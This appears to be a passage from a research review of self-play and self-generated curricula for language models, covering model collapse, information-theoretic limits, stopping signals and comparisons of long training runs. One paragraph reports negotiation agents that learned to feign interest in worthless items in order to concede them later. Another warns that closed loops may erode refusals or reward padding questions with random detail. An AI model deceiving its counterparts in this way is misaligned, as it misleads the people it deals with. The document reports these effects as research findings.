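For the larger model, training with 5 per cent of the human questions worked about as well as training with all of them, but for the smaller model it was 3.6 points worse. The anchor also changed the proposer's questions. The variety of word pairs in R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then rose again as the questions became extremely long. With R-Few, both variety and length stayed steady.

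Human data may not account for all of R-Few's lead over R-Zero, because R-Few also teaches the proposer the required format beforehand and selects the solver's questions differently. Removing either change lowered the larger model's mathematics average from 71.0 to 69.1, erasing more than half of its 3.4-point lead. The solver trained for only 100 steps, too few to show whether the anchor prevents a late collapse like the one in the translation game.

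Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied a loop in which a model inserts bugs into working programs and then repairs them. Unit tests can show that a program is broken, but not whether anyone would make that mistake. Under ordinary self-play, the model kept getting better at repairing its own bugs, but its success on realistic bugs rose and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited.

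The anchor is a pool of 900 reference bugs, in equal numbers from people, from two language models, and from people editing a language model's code. The solver practises on these bugs as well as generated ones, and the proposer earns a bonus when its edit resembles the closest reference edits more than its recent edits have. The average repair rate was 29.1 per cent with ordinary self-play, 29.5 with only the reference bugs added to the solver's practice, 30.9 with only the similarity bonus, and 36.1 with both.

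Most of this gain came from bugs in code that language models had written. The repair rate rose from 8.7 to 21.3 per cent for one source of these bugs and from 12.6 to 21.3 per cent for the other. On human bugs it rose from 63.7 to 65.0 per cent, or about two more repairs out of 127, which could easily be chance. The reference pool reduces drift, but it also pulls the model towards the kinds of bugs it contains. With a pool of only human bugs, the repair rate was 67.5 per cent on human bugs but only 11.8 and 11.0 per cent on the two language-model sources.

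### Repeated training on generated text

A model can also drift without any reward, by learning from text that earlier models wrote. Researchers call this model collapse. Suppose 1 per cent of sentences contain a rare word, and each new model learns from 100 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of the 100 contains the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, later models have no examples to learn the word from.

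*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research on this problem. In 2024, Shumailov and others showed that repeated training on generated data erases improbable content. Gerstgrasser and others replied that the error can stay bounded if developers keep the original data and add generated data to it.

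A simple case shows why. Suppose the first model estimates an average from n human measurements with variance σ². Each model then simulates n new measurements around its own estimate for the next model to use. If each model learns only from the newest measurements, the errors add up, and after k generations the variance of the estimate is kσ²/n. If each model learns from all measurements so far, the variance is

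(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

When generated data is added to the human measurements instead of replacing them, the variance of the model's estimate never exceeds 1.64σ²/n, even if human measurements make up a tiny share of the total. The first model, which used only human measurements, had a variance of σ²/n. After 100 generations, the variance is 100σ²/n with replacement and 1.63σ²/n with accumulation, so accumulation limits the damage but adds no knowledge. In 2025, Dohmatob and others argued that some collapse can persist unless the generated share of the data shrinks towards zero. Other work from that year found that a verifier can prevent collapse by selecting which generated examples to keep.

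Luo and colleagues trained a language model on accumulated generated problems and estimated its mastery of individual school mathematics skills. Strong skills such as handling money improved, while weak ones such as algebra got worse. To counter this, they generated problems aimed at the weak skills and had a stronger outside model check the answers. They also trained each new model from the same base model, which prevents small weight changes from building up over generations. On four reasoning tests, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 71.1 to 72.9, compared with 71.9 for training on human data.

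### Behaviour outside the training tasks

A self-generated mathematics curriculum contains no requests for help with a crime. Neither the solver's reward nor a KL penalty calculated only on mathematics answers depends on whether the solver would refuse such a request. If the training happens to weaken refusals, an isolated loop has no signal to restore them. Developers could include refusals in the replayed data or test for them after every round. The studies of R-Few and code repair report reasoning scores and repair rates, so they do not show whether a small anchor protects safety behaviour.

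A model can pick up unwanted behaviour despite an anchor to human data. The negotiation agents kept training on human dialogues in which people were generally honest, but some still learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could concede them later. In one negotiation, an agent that valued only hats first asked for the books as well, then gave up the books and took both hats, for the full 10 points. This agent also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, so its training may not be the only cause.

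### How far an anchored learner can move

An anchor limits improvement as well as drift. Suppose human Diplomacy players choose a standard move 10,000 times as often as an unusual one. Under the formula for the best policy, the agent chooses the two moves equally often only if the unusual one is better by

λ × ln 10,000 = 9.2λ

With a λ of 0.1, the unusual move would have to add 92 percentage points to the expected score, but with a λ of 0.001, it would have to add only 0.9. A move to which the imitation model gives zero probability is never chosen, whatever λ is.

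This drawback is hard to justify where success does not depend on other people's conventions. DORA used no human data and averaged 78 per cent over 26 games against top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy. When two players have directly opposed interests, an equilibrium strategy is safe whatever the opponent's habits, so the agent does not need to preserve any human conventions.

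## Can a closed loop produce anything new to learn, and can we measure when it stops?

DORA learned strong play without any human games, which seems to conflict with the data processing inequality. According to this theorem of information theory, processing a message cannot increase the information it contains about its subject, which seems to mean that a model can't learn anything new by training on its own output.

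The argument has four premises:

1. There is something to learn, X, such as the right answers to a set of questions.
2. What the model writes depends only on its parameters and on random numbers.
3. The random numbers have nothing to do with X.
4. The next model depends only on the old model, on what it wrote, and on more random numbers.

X can then influence the new model only through the old one. The mutual information I(X; M) measures how much knowing model M reduces the uncertainty about X, and the inequality gives

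I(X; M_new) ≤ I(X; M_old)

Suppose X is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, so there is 1 bit to learn. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time has 0.53 bits of information about X. If a new model learns the old one's answer but copies it wrongly one time in ten, it is right 82 per cent of the time and has 0.32 bits. The new model cannot get more than 0.53 bits from the old model's answer, however it processes that answer.

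Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, use this argument to distinguish two kinds of loop. In a closed loop the premises hold, and they predict a gradual loss of knowledge. In an open loop, an outside signal S, such as a proof checker or a fixed judge, also affects training. The limit is then

I(X; M_new) ≤ I(X; M_old) + I(X; S | M_old)

The last term is the information S provides about X beyond what the model already contains. In the example, an answer key would add the missing 0.47 bits.

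The signal also has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues describe a judge that had to infer a user's unstated criteria and was trained repeatedly on its own earlier judgements. It accepted fewer responses after each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the responses stayed the same. Li and colleagues give no figures for this case.

The inequality sets an upper limit but does not imply a decline. Li and colleagues predict a decline because they also assume that sampling and training lose some information each time. In their closed loop, the new model learns only from the old one's output. R-Zero and similar systems continue training from the current parameters, so they don't have to lose any information.

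Information is also different from accuracy. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has a full bit of information about each answer, because reversing its responses would make them all correct. A closed loop can therefore make a model more accurate by making better use of the information it already has.

### What computing adds

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, so an observer who knows the rules has, in this sense, complete information about good play, but a program that knows only the rules plays badly. AlphaZero's training used computation to turn such rules into skill. This doesn't violate the inequality, which doesn't measure skill.

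This also weakens the distinction between open and closed loops. The result of a game counts as an outside signal. It adds no information in the formula's sense if the model already knows the rules, but self-play still works. The original argument remains strong for facts that nobody can work out, such as the date a village hall opened. A model can't compute that date if it is in neither its parameters nor its reading material.

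Computing can also produce useless data. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps, where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. They tried three rules that take the same amount of computing to run. The models mastered the first rule's periodic patterns almost at once, never learned to predict the second rule's patterns, and kept improving on the third's as training went on.

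### The gap between checking and generating

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, it is hard to recover two large primes from their product, but easy to check them by multiplying. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes a similar kind of hidden knowledge in language models. The responses a model rates highest are often good, but finding them may take a lot of computation. Training on those responses makes the model produce them directly, which the paper calls sharpening.

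The same gap limits how far a model can improve by checking its own work. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers to each problem are right, 25 per cent contain arithmetic slips, and 15 per cent misread the question. The model's check catches every slip but no misreading, so 80 per cent of the answers that pass are right. If training on those answers removes the slips, the model is right 80 per cent of the time and all its answers pass the check. Further rounds of training teach it nothing unless the check improves.

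*Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gain on school mathematics problems by judging and filtering their own answers. When Qwen-1.5 models judged their answers directly, the relative gain was 7.5 per cent at 7 billion parameters, −6.1 per cent at 14 billion (filtering made the selection worse), and 4.6 per cent at 72 billion. When the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, its gain was 1.8 per cent. A larger model is therefore not always a better judge of its own answers, and the method of judging matters.

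### Structure that a limited learner can absorb

Finzi and colleagues define a measure of learnable information, called epiplexity, that depends on the learner's computing power. Consider every program P that can predict the data x within a given computing budget. The best one, P*, minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(x)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the number of bits that it leaves unpredicted. The epiplexity S is the length of P*, and the bounded entropy H is what P* leaves unpredicted.

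Suppose three programs are available for a million bits of data.

| Program | Length | Left unpredicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Fast but approximate | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 |
| Slow but detailed | 50,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 |

For a learner that can run the slow program, S is 50,000 and H is 300,000. For a learner that can run only the fast one, S is 20,000 and H is 600,000. For a learner that can run neither, S is 100 and the data look completely random.

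Nobody can search all programs, so researchers estimate S from a training run:

S ≈ Σ (error when the learner first meets an item − final model's error on that item)

In the earlier example of a curious agent, the total is 55 bits for the corridor, whose error fell from 10 bits to zero, and zero for the random screen, whose error never falls. Finzi and colleagues warn that this estimate isn't rigorous. A stricter method is typically 2 to 10 times slower and gives smaller values, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly. They also stress that structure in the data may not help with a particular task.

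### Learnable information during self-play

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper by Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), argues that loops stall when they produce more data without more learnable information. The researchers tested this on Absolute Zero's three kinds of Python exercise.

In the first experiment, three proposers wrote exercises, and models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from them. The stronger proposers' exercises contained more learnable information. Exercises whose answer was a program contained much more than those whose answer was an input or an output. The estimated amount rose with the learner's size up to a point and then fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to larger models memorizing the data instead of finding patterns in it.

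In the second experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model went through nine iterations of self-play. The table shows the estimated epiplexity of the model's exercises, in thousands of bits.

| Iteration | Write the program | Find the input | Predict the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
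| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

Over the same iterations, the solver's reward rose on all three kinds of exercise. On exercises that involve finding inputs, it rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while the proposer's reward fell from −0.15 to −0.46. Liu and colleagues conclude that a rising reward can hide an unstable supply of learnable information. They also say that the solver declined and its problems became narrower, but for these iterations they list only rewards, not test scores.

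The jumps may come partly from the measurement method. Each column switches between two levels, with almost no values in between. The procedure trains a learner for several passes through the data and takes the estimate from the pass with the lowest total description length. If two passes are nearly tied, a slight change in the data could change which pass is selected and make the estimate jump.

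Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as small and diagnostic. They note that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated, and that it can't replace test accuracy because some learnable structure is useless for the task. They recommend keeping tasks easier to set and check than to solve, letting the model's size and reasoning time grow, and having the loop look for outside material. Their experiments did not test whether these changes would sustain improvement.

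A more direct test is to reward a generator for learnable information. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) did this without a verifier in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using two copies of GPT-2, an early language model. One copy wrote text and the other trained on it. The generator's reward was the fall in the learner's error over all the text generated so far.

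Other rewards led to familiar failures. A generator rewarded for predictable text became highly repetitive, and when the reward considered only the latest batch, the text drifted towards noise. The full reward avoided both problems, but its benefit was small. After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the learner averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original model and 76.0 for one trained on text from a frozen generator. All the learners also became worse at predicting real text.

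When both copies started from random weights, the loop brought essentially no improvement. This fits the view that the gains came from knowledge GPT-2 already had.

### A warning signal from the previous round

Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper signal for deciding when to stop a loop such as R-Zero. It needs no answer key, unlike the Model Collapse Step or the gap between self-agreement and accuracy. Their method works as follows:

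1. After each round, fine-tune a fresh 160-million-parameter model on that round's questions and answers.
2. Use it to score those texts and the next round's texts. The cost of a text is its average −log probability per token.
3. The signal C is the new round's average cost minus the old round's.
4. Stop when C stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

They call C the learnable information gain. Let p_old and p_new be the distributions of the two rounds, and let Q be the small model. For any distribution p,

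−log Q = −log p + log(p/Q)

so averaging over texts from p gives a cost of H(p) + D(p‖Q), where H is the entropy and D the KL divergence. The signal is therefore

C = H(p_new) + D(p_new‖Q) − H(p_old) − D(p_old‖Q)

If the small model has learned the old round exactly, Q equals p_old and the last term is zero, so

C = D(p_new‖p_old) + H(p_new) − H(p_old)

In practice the small model is imperfect, but when the two rounds have the same distribution its errors cancel and C is still zero.

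Suppose half of the old problems were about tickets, a quarter about trains, an eighth about clocks and an eighth about coins. The table ignores all other differences between problems.

| New round | KL divergence | Entropy change | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares of all four | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| Tickets only | 1 | −1.75 | −0.75 |
| Coins only | 3 | −1.75 | 1.25 |

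C is positive for the coin problems even though the loop now produces only one type of problem, because that type used to be rare. If the next round also contains only coin problems, C falls to zero.

### The fifteen-round run

In the run where accuracy peaked at round 4, C reached zero at round 3 and then fluctuated around zero. According to Wang and colleagues, the four common warning signs did not reveal the decline because each reflects only the grading, only the model or only the generated text.

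Wang and colleagues also sampled eight solutions to each of 500 unseen problems at several points in the run.

| Round | Accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Distinct correct solution paths per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The model therefore could no longer solve some problems, even with repeated attempts. The paper dates the decline from round 9, but accuracy had already dropped by almost 5 points at round 8.

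It is also unclear how closed this loop was. Wang and colleagues first describe it as R-Zero, but later as a plain loop of their own that graded answers against the correct answers. Their separate R-Zero run peaked at round 9. If the plain loop did use correct answers, it received outside information, so the data processing argument cannot explain its decline.

They then applied the stopping rule to six methods, including STaR, which trains on the model's own correct reasoning, and SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human responses to its own. The table shows accuracy on unseen problems, with the round in brackets.

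| Method | Best round | Where the signal stops | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 (9) | 44.9 (6) | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 (7) | 46.6 (6) | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 47.2 (7) | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 47.9 (8) | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 48.4 (7) | 45.5 |

On average, the rule kept accuracy at 46.3 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent at round 15. Ending training when accuracy on held-out problems stopped rising did slightly better, at 47.0 per cent, but that requires an answer key, so the signal is most useful when none exists. The signal adds about 2 per cent to the computation for an 8-billion-parameter model.

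The signal also fell below the threshold one round before the peak with a Llama model and on programming problems. But when a loop switched from mathematics to programming, a small model fitted to the mathematics data gave the warning two rounds after the peak. Refitting it on the first programming round restored the early warning.

Wang and colleagues also use the score to give more weight to unfamiliar questions and answers during training. On seven mathematics tests, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.2 with neither the weighting nor the stopping rule, 52.5 with the stopping rule alone and 53.6 with both.

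A low signal doesn't prove that the solver has nothing left to learn. The calculation doesn't use the solver's parameters, so C could be near zero while a solver is still learning from problems of the same kind. Wang and colleagues prove that the signal falls over time only for loops whose successive rounds change less and less. They acknowledge that they observed the rise, plateau and decline but did not derive them from a theorem.

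A high signal can also be misleading. A loop that alternates between the same algebra and geometry problems would have a positive C every round, because each round is compared only with the one before. Su and colleagues avoid this weakness by measuring the learner's error on all the text generated so far.

### Would random text count as a gain?

Random text is hard to predict, so the first round that contains it raises C. If the next round contains the same kind of randomness in the same proportion, the added difficulty appears in both averages and cancels. Noise remains a problem when it increases or keeps changing.

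Suppose ordinary text takes 2 bits per token to encode and random digits take 3.3 bits each. If irrelevant serial numbers grow from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent of the text, their higher entropy alone adds 0.13 bits per token to C each round. The solver learns nothing from these numbers, but the signal could stay above its threshold. Wang and colleagues checked that differences in length and formatting did not explain their results, but did not check for random content.

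Their difficulty filter, which works like R-Zero's gate, would remove some of the noise. If a question is gibberish, the solver's answers will probably either scatter widely or all be the same default reply, and the filter rejects the question in both cases.

But like that gate, it would admit most readable questions that leave the solver guessing between a few answers. It is also unaffected by irrelevant serial numbers in an otherwise suitable problem.

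Giving more weight to unfamiliar questions could make this worse. If two questions earn the proposer the same above-average reward, the one with less predictable wording affects its training more. The weighting could therefore encourage the proposer to add random detail to its questions, much as a curiosity reward draws an agent to TV static.

C measures only novelty, but Hughes and colleagues also require an open-ended system's output to be learnable. A developer could test this by training a small model on half of the new round and measuring how much its error on the other half drops. Recurring methods and problem types would reduce that error, but random serial numbers would not.

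## Which self-generated curricula have kept improving, and for how long?

Few published runs are long enough to show that a self-generated curriculum keeps improving a model. Most reports of success cover three to ten rounds, which may be too few to reveal a late decline like R-Zero's. The most convincing long runs use a program to check answers, as in the 200 rounds of Self-Guided Self-Play on Lean proofs. They also draw on a lot of human material, so it is hard to say whether the checking or the human material sustains the improvement.

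### Proofs and software repairs

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a search based on AlphaZero's. For AlphaProof's main training, a language model translated about 1 million human-written problems into about 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then spent about 80,000 TPU-days trying to prove or disprove them (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Mistranslated problems are still usable, because AlphaProof can also learn from disproving false statements. Its results on unseen problems improved throughout this training.

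AlphaProof uses a generated curriculum when it cannot solve a problem. A generator writes variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems and a set of undergraduate competition problems, this raised the solve rate 15 percentage points above that of a search using 12 TPU-hours per problem. Many of the new solutions came within 50 TPU-days per problem, and AlphaProof found more as training continued.

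But 50 TPU-days is 100 times as much computation as 12 TPU-hours. Increasing the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, had added just over 10 points. If that trend continued, 100 times as much search would add about 8 points without any variants. The variants probably helped, but by less than the full 15 points.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model at Meta to break and repair real software. They supplied software projects that were ready to run, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. The loop works as follows:

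1. The proposer explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and introduces a bug.
2. It removes or weakens some of the tests to hide the bug.
3. A program checks that the bug makes working tests fail and that every changed file contributes to it.
4. The solver sees what the proposer changed in the tests and tries to repair the code. The original tests decide whether it has succeeded.
5. The same model trains on both roles. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the solver.

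The model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on a test of 500 real software issues and by 7.8 on a harder test of 731. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. The test issues were written in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never used, so the model's improvement extended beyond the kind of task it trained on.

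The proposer needed specific instructions. When the researchers just asked it for bugs, it mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. The best results came from telling the proposer either to remove large pieces of code or to undo past changes recorded in the project's history.

Rewarding the proposer according to difficulty worked only slightly better than a flat reward for any valid bug. Under the difficulty reward, the proposer received 1 − 1.8p for a valid bug with pass rate p, or −0.8 if the solver always or never succeeded. Wei and colleagues suspect that a pass rate from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the proposer much. Training the solver only on saved bugs from earlier runs worked less well than full self-play, which suggests that fresh bugs help. But the self-play model also practised introducing bugs,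 which may have taught it something about repairing them.

### Models as judges

Two papers report long training runs in which no program checked the answers. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one 3-billion-parameter model as proposer, solver and judge. The judge scores questions for clarity and answers for correctness, but its own reward depends only on writing the score in the right format. A question enters the training pool if the judge gives it at least 0.7 out of 1.

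Chen and colleagues report improvement for over 250 training steps, compared with 45 solver steps in R-Zero's original three rounds. In the best version, the proposer sometimes received an example from a pool that started with 967 human questions, without their answers. The average score on 22 tests rose from 55.3 to 59.9. Without the method's quality filter, the average reached only 56.2.

The paper's evidence of stability is that new questions kept passing the filter. But the proposer, solver and judge all share one network, so the judge's standards could have changed along with the questions. The shared network also explains why the average score still rose to 57.8 when the solver's answers were left out of training. More than half of the gain therefore did not require rewarding better answers.

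Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, use a separate judge and train it alongside the solver. The judge does not learn from its own scores but from pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer built up from smaller subtasks should beat the solver's answer in a single attempt.

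Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions. It chose the solver's answer in 88 per cent of decided comparisons at first and in about 66 per cent later. It chose the answer built from subtasks in 21 per cent of comparisons in the first round, in more than half from round 4, and in 70 to 80 per cent later. Most of the labels favouring the subtask-built answer were therefore wrong at the start, yet the solver still improved.

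Over ten rounds, a 4-billion-parameter solver's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. When the judge was frozen instead of trained, the solver did about as well for three rounds, then levelled off and ended at 52.7 and 16.4. Training the judge seems to have prolonged the improvement, but on checkable tasks the solver still gained 7.8 points with the frozen judge, compared with 9.5 with the trained one. The judge began as an existing reward model trained on preference data, so the system as a whole did not start from "zero data", despite the paper's title.

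### Loops that level off

*Dr. Zero*, which Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) developed at Meta Superintelligence Labs, trains models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer also searches, and writes questions that take one to four steps to answer. A 3-billion-parameter model answered 30.4, 31.9 and 32.6 per cent of test questions correctly after the first three rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.6, 37.2 and 36.0 per cent. Further rounds brought little or no improvement for either model.

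The curriculum may not have caused the larger model's decline. Yue and colleagues report that the most common cause of failed training was a mismatch in how the system encoded text between search steps, and that this affected the larger model more often.

In *MM-Zero*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect of size. Their system generates images as well as questions. A proposer describes a picture, a coder writes a program to draw it, and a solver answers questions about it and trains on its own majority answers. A 4-billion-parameter model gained nothing after the first round, while an 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 50.7 to 54.1 in three rounds and to 54.5 in five.

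The last two rounds added only 0.4 points. The same untrained model scored 50.7 in one comparison and 50.3 in another, so that gain may be measurement error. The evidence that variety mattered is stronger. Without a penalty for overusing one type of image, the images narrowed to easily drawn types such as histograms, and the average score fell from 51.7 in the first round to 49.4 in the third, below its starting level.

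*EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from human-written problems with known answers, and the model generates only the steps between problem and answer. The model first sees the answer and writes a solution that leads to it. It then practises completing that solution from shorter and shorter beginnings, until it has only the problem. All three models tested for three rounds did best after the second. The method stops helping when the model cannot write a valid solution even when given the answer. About 10 per cent of the problems that stayed unsolved had wrong answers in the original dataset.

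*RemoteZero* levelled off more slowly. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find places in aerial images, such as a suitable site for an emergency landing. The model draws a box, and the previous round's version of the model judges whether the area inside fits the request. A larger outside model made the first judgements. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 71.3 per cent between the first and sixth rounds, but the last round added only 0.5 points.

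In another experiment, Yao and colleagues doubled the number of requests at each stage, and the gains continued. They conclude that limited data was the main cause of the plateau. However, they simulated the growing supply by sampling from the same dataset, starting with a smaller pool. The experiment shows that more data helps, but it doesn't show that new data would restart improvement in a model that has already levelled off.

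### The runs side by side

The scores come from different tests, so they show each system's progress over time but not which system is best.

| System | Model size | Source of truth | Proposer | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, on variants | 3B | Lean | Separate generator | Hundreds of TPU-days per problem | 15 points above a much shorter search |
| Self-play SWE-RL | 32B | Software tests | Trained | One continuous run | Gains of 10.4 and 7.8 points |
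| Multi-Agent Evolve | 3B | The model as judge | Trained | Over 250 steps | 55.3 to 59.9 |
| J-Zero | 4B | Reward model, trained | Trained | 10 rounds | 44.9 to 54.4, still rising |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 4B | Reward model, frozen | Trained | Flat after round 3 | 44.9 to 52.7 |
| MM-Zero | 8B | Drawing check and majority vote | Trained | 5 rounds | 50.7 to 54.5, rising slowly |
| MM-Zero | 4B | Drawing check and majority vote | Trained | 3 rounds | Flat after round 1 |
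| Dr. Zero | 3B | Proposer's answers, from Wikipedia | Trained | 3 rounds | 30.4 to 32.6, then little change |
| Dr. Zero | 7B | Proposer's answers, from Wikipedia | Trained | 3 rounds | Best at round 2 |
| EvoCoT | 1.5B to 8B | Human answer key | None (human problems) | 3 rounds | Best at round 2 |
| RemoteZero | 8B | Previous version as judge | None (existing requests) | 6 rounds | 63.2 to 71.3, nearly flat at the end |

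### Rounds, best checkpoints and averages

The amount of training in a round varies between systems. J-Zero trains its solver for 15 steps per round and MM-Zero for 20, so J-Zero's ten rounds come to 150 steps. Multi-Agent Evolve's 250 steps equal about 17 J-Zero rounds. All six methods in the earlier fifteen-round comparison ended below their peaks, so a system that is still improving at round five could easily decline if trained for longer.

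Reporting only the best checkpoint hides such a decline. Chu and colleagues stop training when the average on either kind of task starts to drop, and they plot each method only up to its best round, so every curve ends at its highest point. Dr. Zero's main result for the larger model is the score from round two, though the paper separately reports the lower score from round three. J-Zero reached the end of its training budget without a drop, which is better evidence than a curve that stops at its peak, but a drop could still have come in an eleventh round.

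Choosing the best of several noisy scores also makes a method look better than it is. If a model did not change and each round's average score had a random error of 1 point, the best of ten rounds would typically be about 1.5 points above the true score.

A model's average score can rise while it gets worse at a task it trained on. EvoCoT raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average on six tests from 51.2 to 53.5, but lowered its score on MATH, one of the two collections it had trained on, from 79.7 to 76.5. Most of the rise came from two small competitions, with three more problems solved on each. Multi-Agent Evolve's best version scored 35.5 on another small competition set, down from 39.8 before training. With Dr. Zero, the larger model's accuracy on one set of multi-step questions fell from 36.1 to 31.9 per cent over three rounds, while its accuracy on a set of simpler questions rose.

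### What the longer runs have in common

AlphaProof, Self-play SWE-RL and Self-Guided Self-Play all check answers by running a program, and their proposers work from human material, either a target problem or an existing software project. That material supplies variety the proposer would otherwise have to create. The two long runs without such a program also use information from outside the training loop. Multi-Agent Evolve's best version uses human questions, and J-Zero's judge starts with information about which responses are better.

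Dr. Zero and the smaller MM-Zero model both had a trained proposer and still levelled off, so training the proposer is not enough to keep a run improving. Model size does not explain how long runs improved either, since the larger model improved for longer in MM-Zero and the smaller one did in Dr. Zero.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of outside checking from the effects of other differences. AlphaProof used far more computation than the small language-model experiments, and Self-play SWE-RL started from a much larger model that already specialized in code. Mathematics and programming may also be easier subjects in which to keep generating useful tasks. A fairer test would be to train the same model on the same subject for several hundred steps, change only what the answers are checked against, and report the results of every round, including those after the peak.
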